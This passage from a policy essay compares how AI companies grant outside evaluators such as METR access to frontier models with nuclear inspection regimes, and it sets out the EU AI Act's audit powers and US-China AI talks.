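| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, used by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and evaluators may object publicly |
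| Third, used by METR | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second |

The tiers serve a similar purpose to the facility attachments, but Anthropic chooses its evaluators and sets the terms, whereas a West German company could not choose its inspector or send him away. Reuters also reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property is often what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks.

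For example, METR studied how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The study began before the embedding arrangement and was separate from it. METR reviewed internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported METR's conclusion that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

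METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can therefore see the conclusion but little of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would also show competitors how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

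McCandlish's argument is plausible, since Urenco's commercial and security reasons for secrecy coincided in the same way. But the company that benefits from the secrecy also judges what is dangerous. Under managed access a host hides things from the inspector, whereas Anthropic mostly let METR see the evidence and hid it from the public. METR could disclose that redactions had affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The IAEA's inspection reports give outsiders less information.

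Cotra's objection also applies here, since other researchers can't build safety standards on judgements whose basis they can't examine. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without making the secrets public. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so two careful teams might well disagree.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and two AI safety companies, Apollo Research and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, which it had made in the White House accord.

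Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed that accord with President Donald Trump on 29 September. Anthropic says it includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Trump called it an agreement to "self-police", according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and a company that disliked its auditor could look for another.

These arrangements are still far from the most demanding audits that researchers have described, which would include short-notice visits, destructive tests on hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researchers who defined this level of audit as saying it is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

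### What governments can demand

The European Commission has stronger powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. Gomes explains that the act presumes a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is capable enough to pose a systemic risk, and places extra duties on its maker.

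Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents. If these are not sufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the company's usual interface or other technical means, including access to source code. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. As with Euratom, the Commission deals with companies directly, without having to go through their governments.

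In return, Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, request only data that is strictly necessary, secure what they collect and delete it once they no longer need it. These duties are more specific than the secrecy rule in the IAEA's Statute. The duty to delete is especially useful because deleted data can't leak. However, the articles on general-purpose models don't give officials an express right to enter a data centre, count chips or install instruments. The Commission can therefore test the model a company shows it, but it has no evident way to find one the company hasn't disclosed.

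The United States and China have agreed on much less. At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was to meet by November. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two presidents would advance it at their meeting in Shenzhen later that month.

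According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in control. They had also agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. He did not mention inspections. The two governments could share test methods without showing each other a data centre, and a warning channel depends on each side choosing to report its own accidents.
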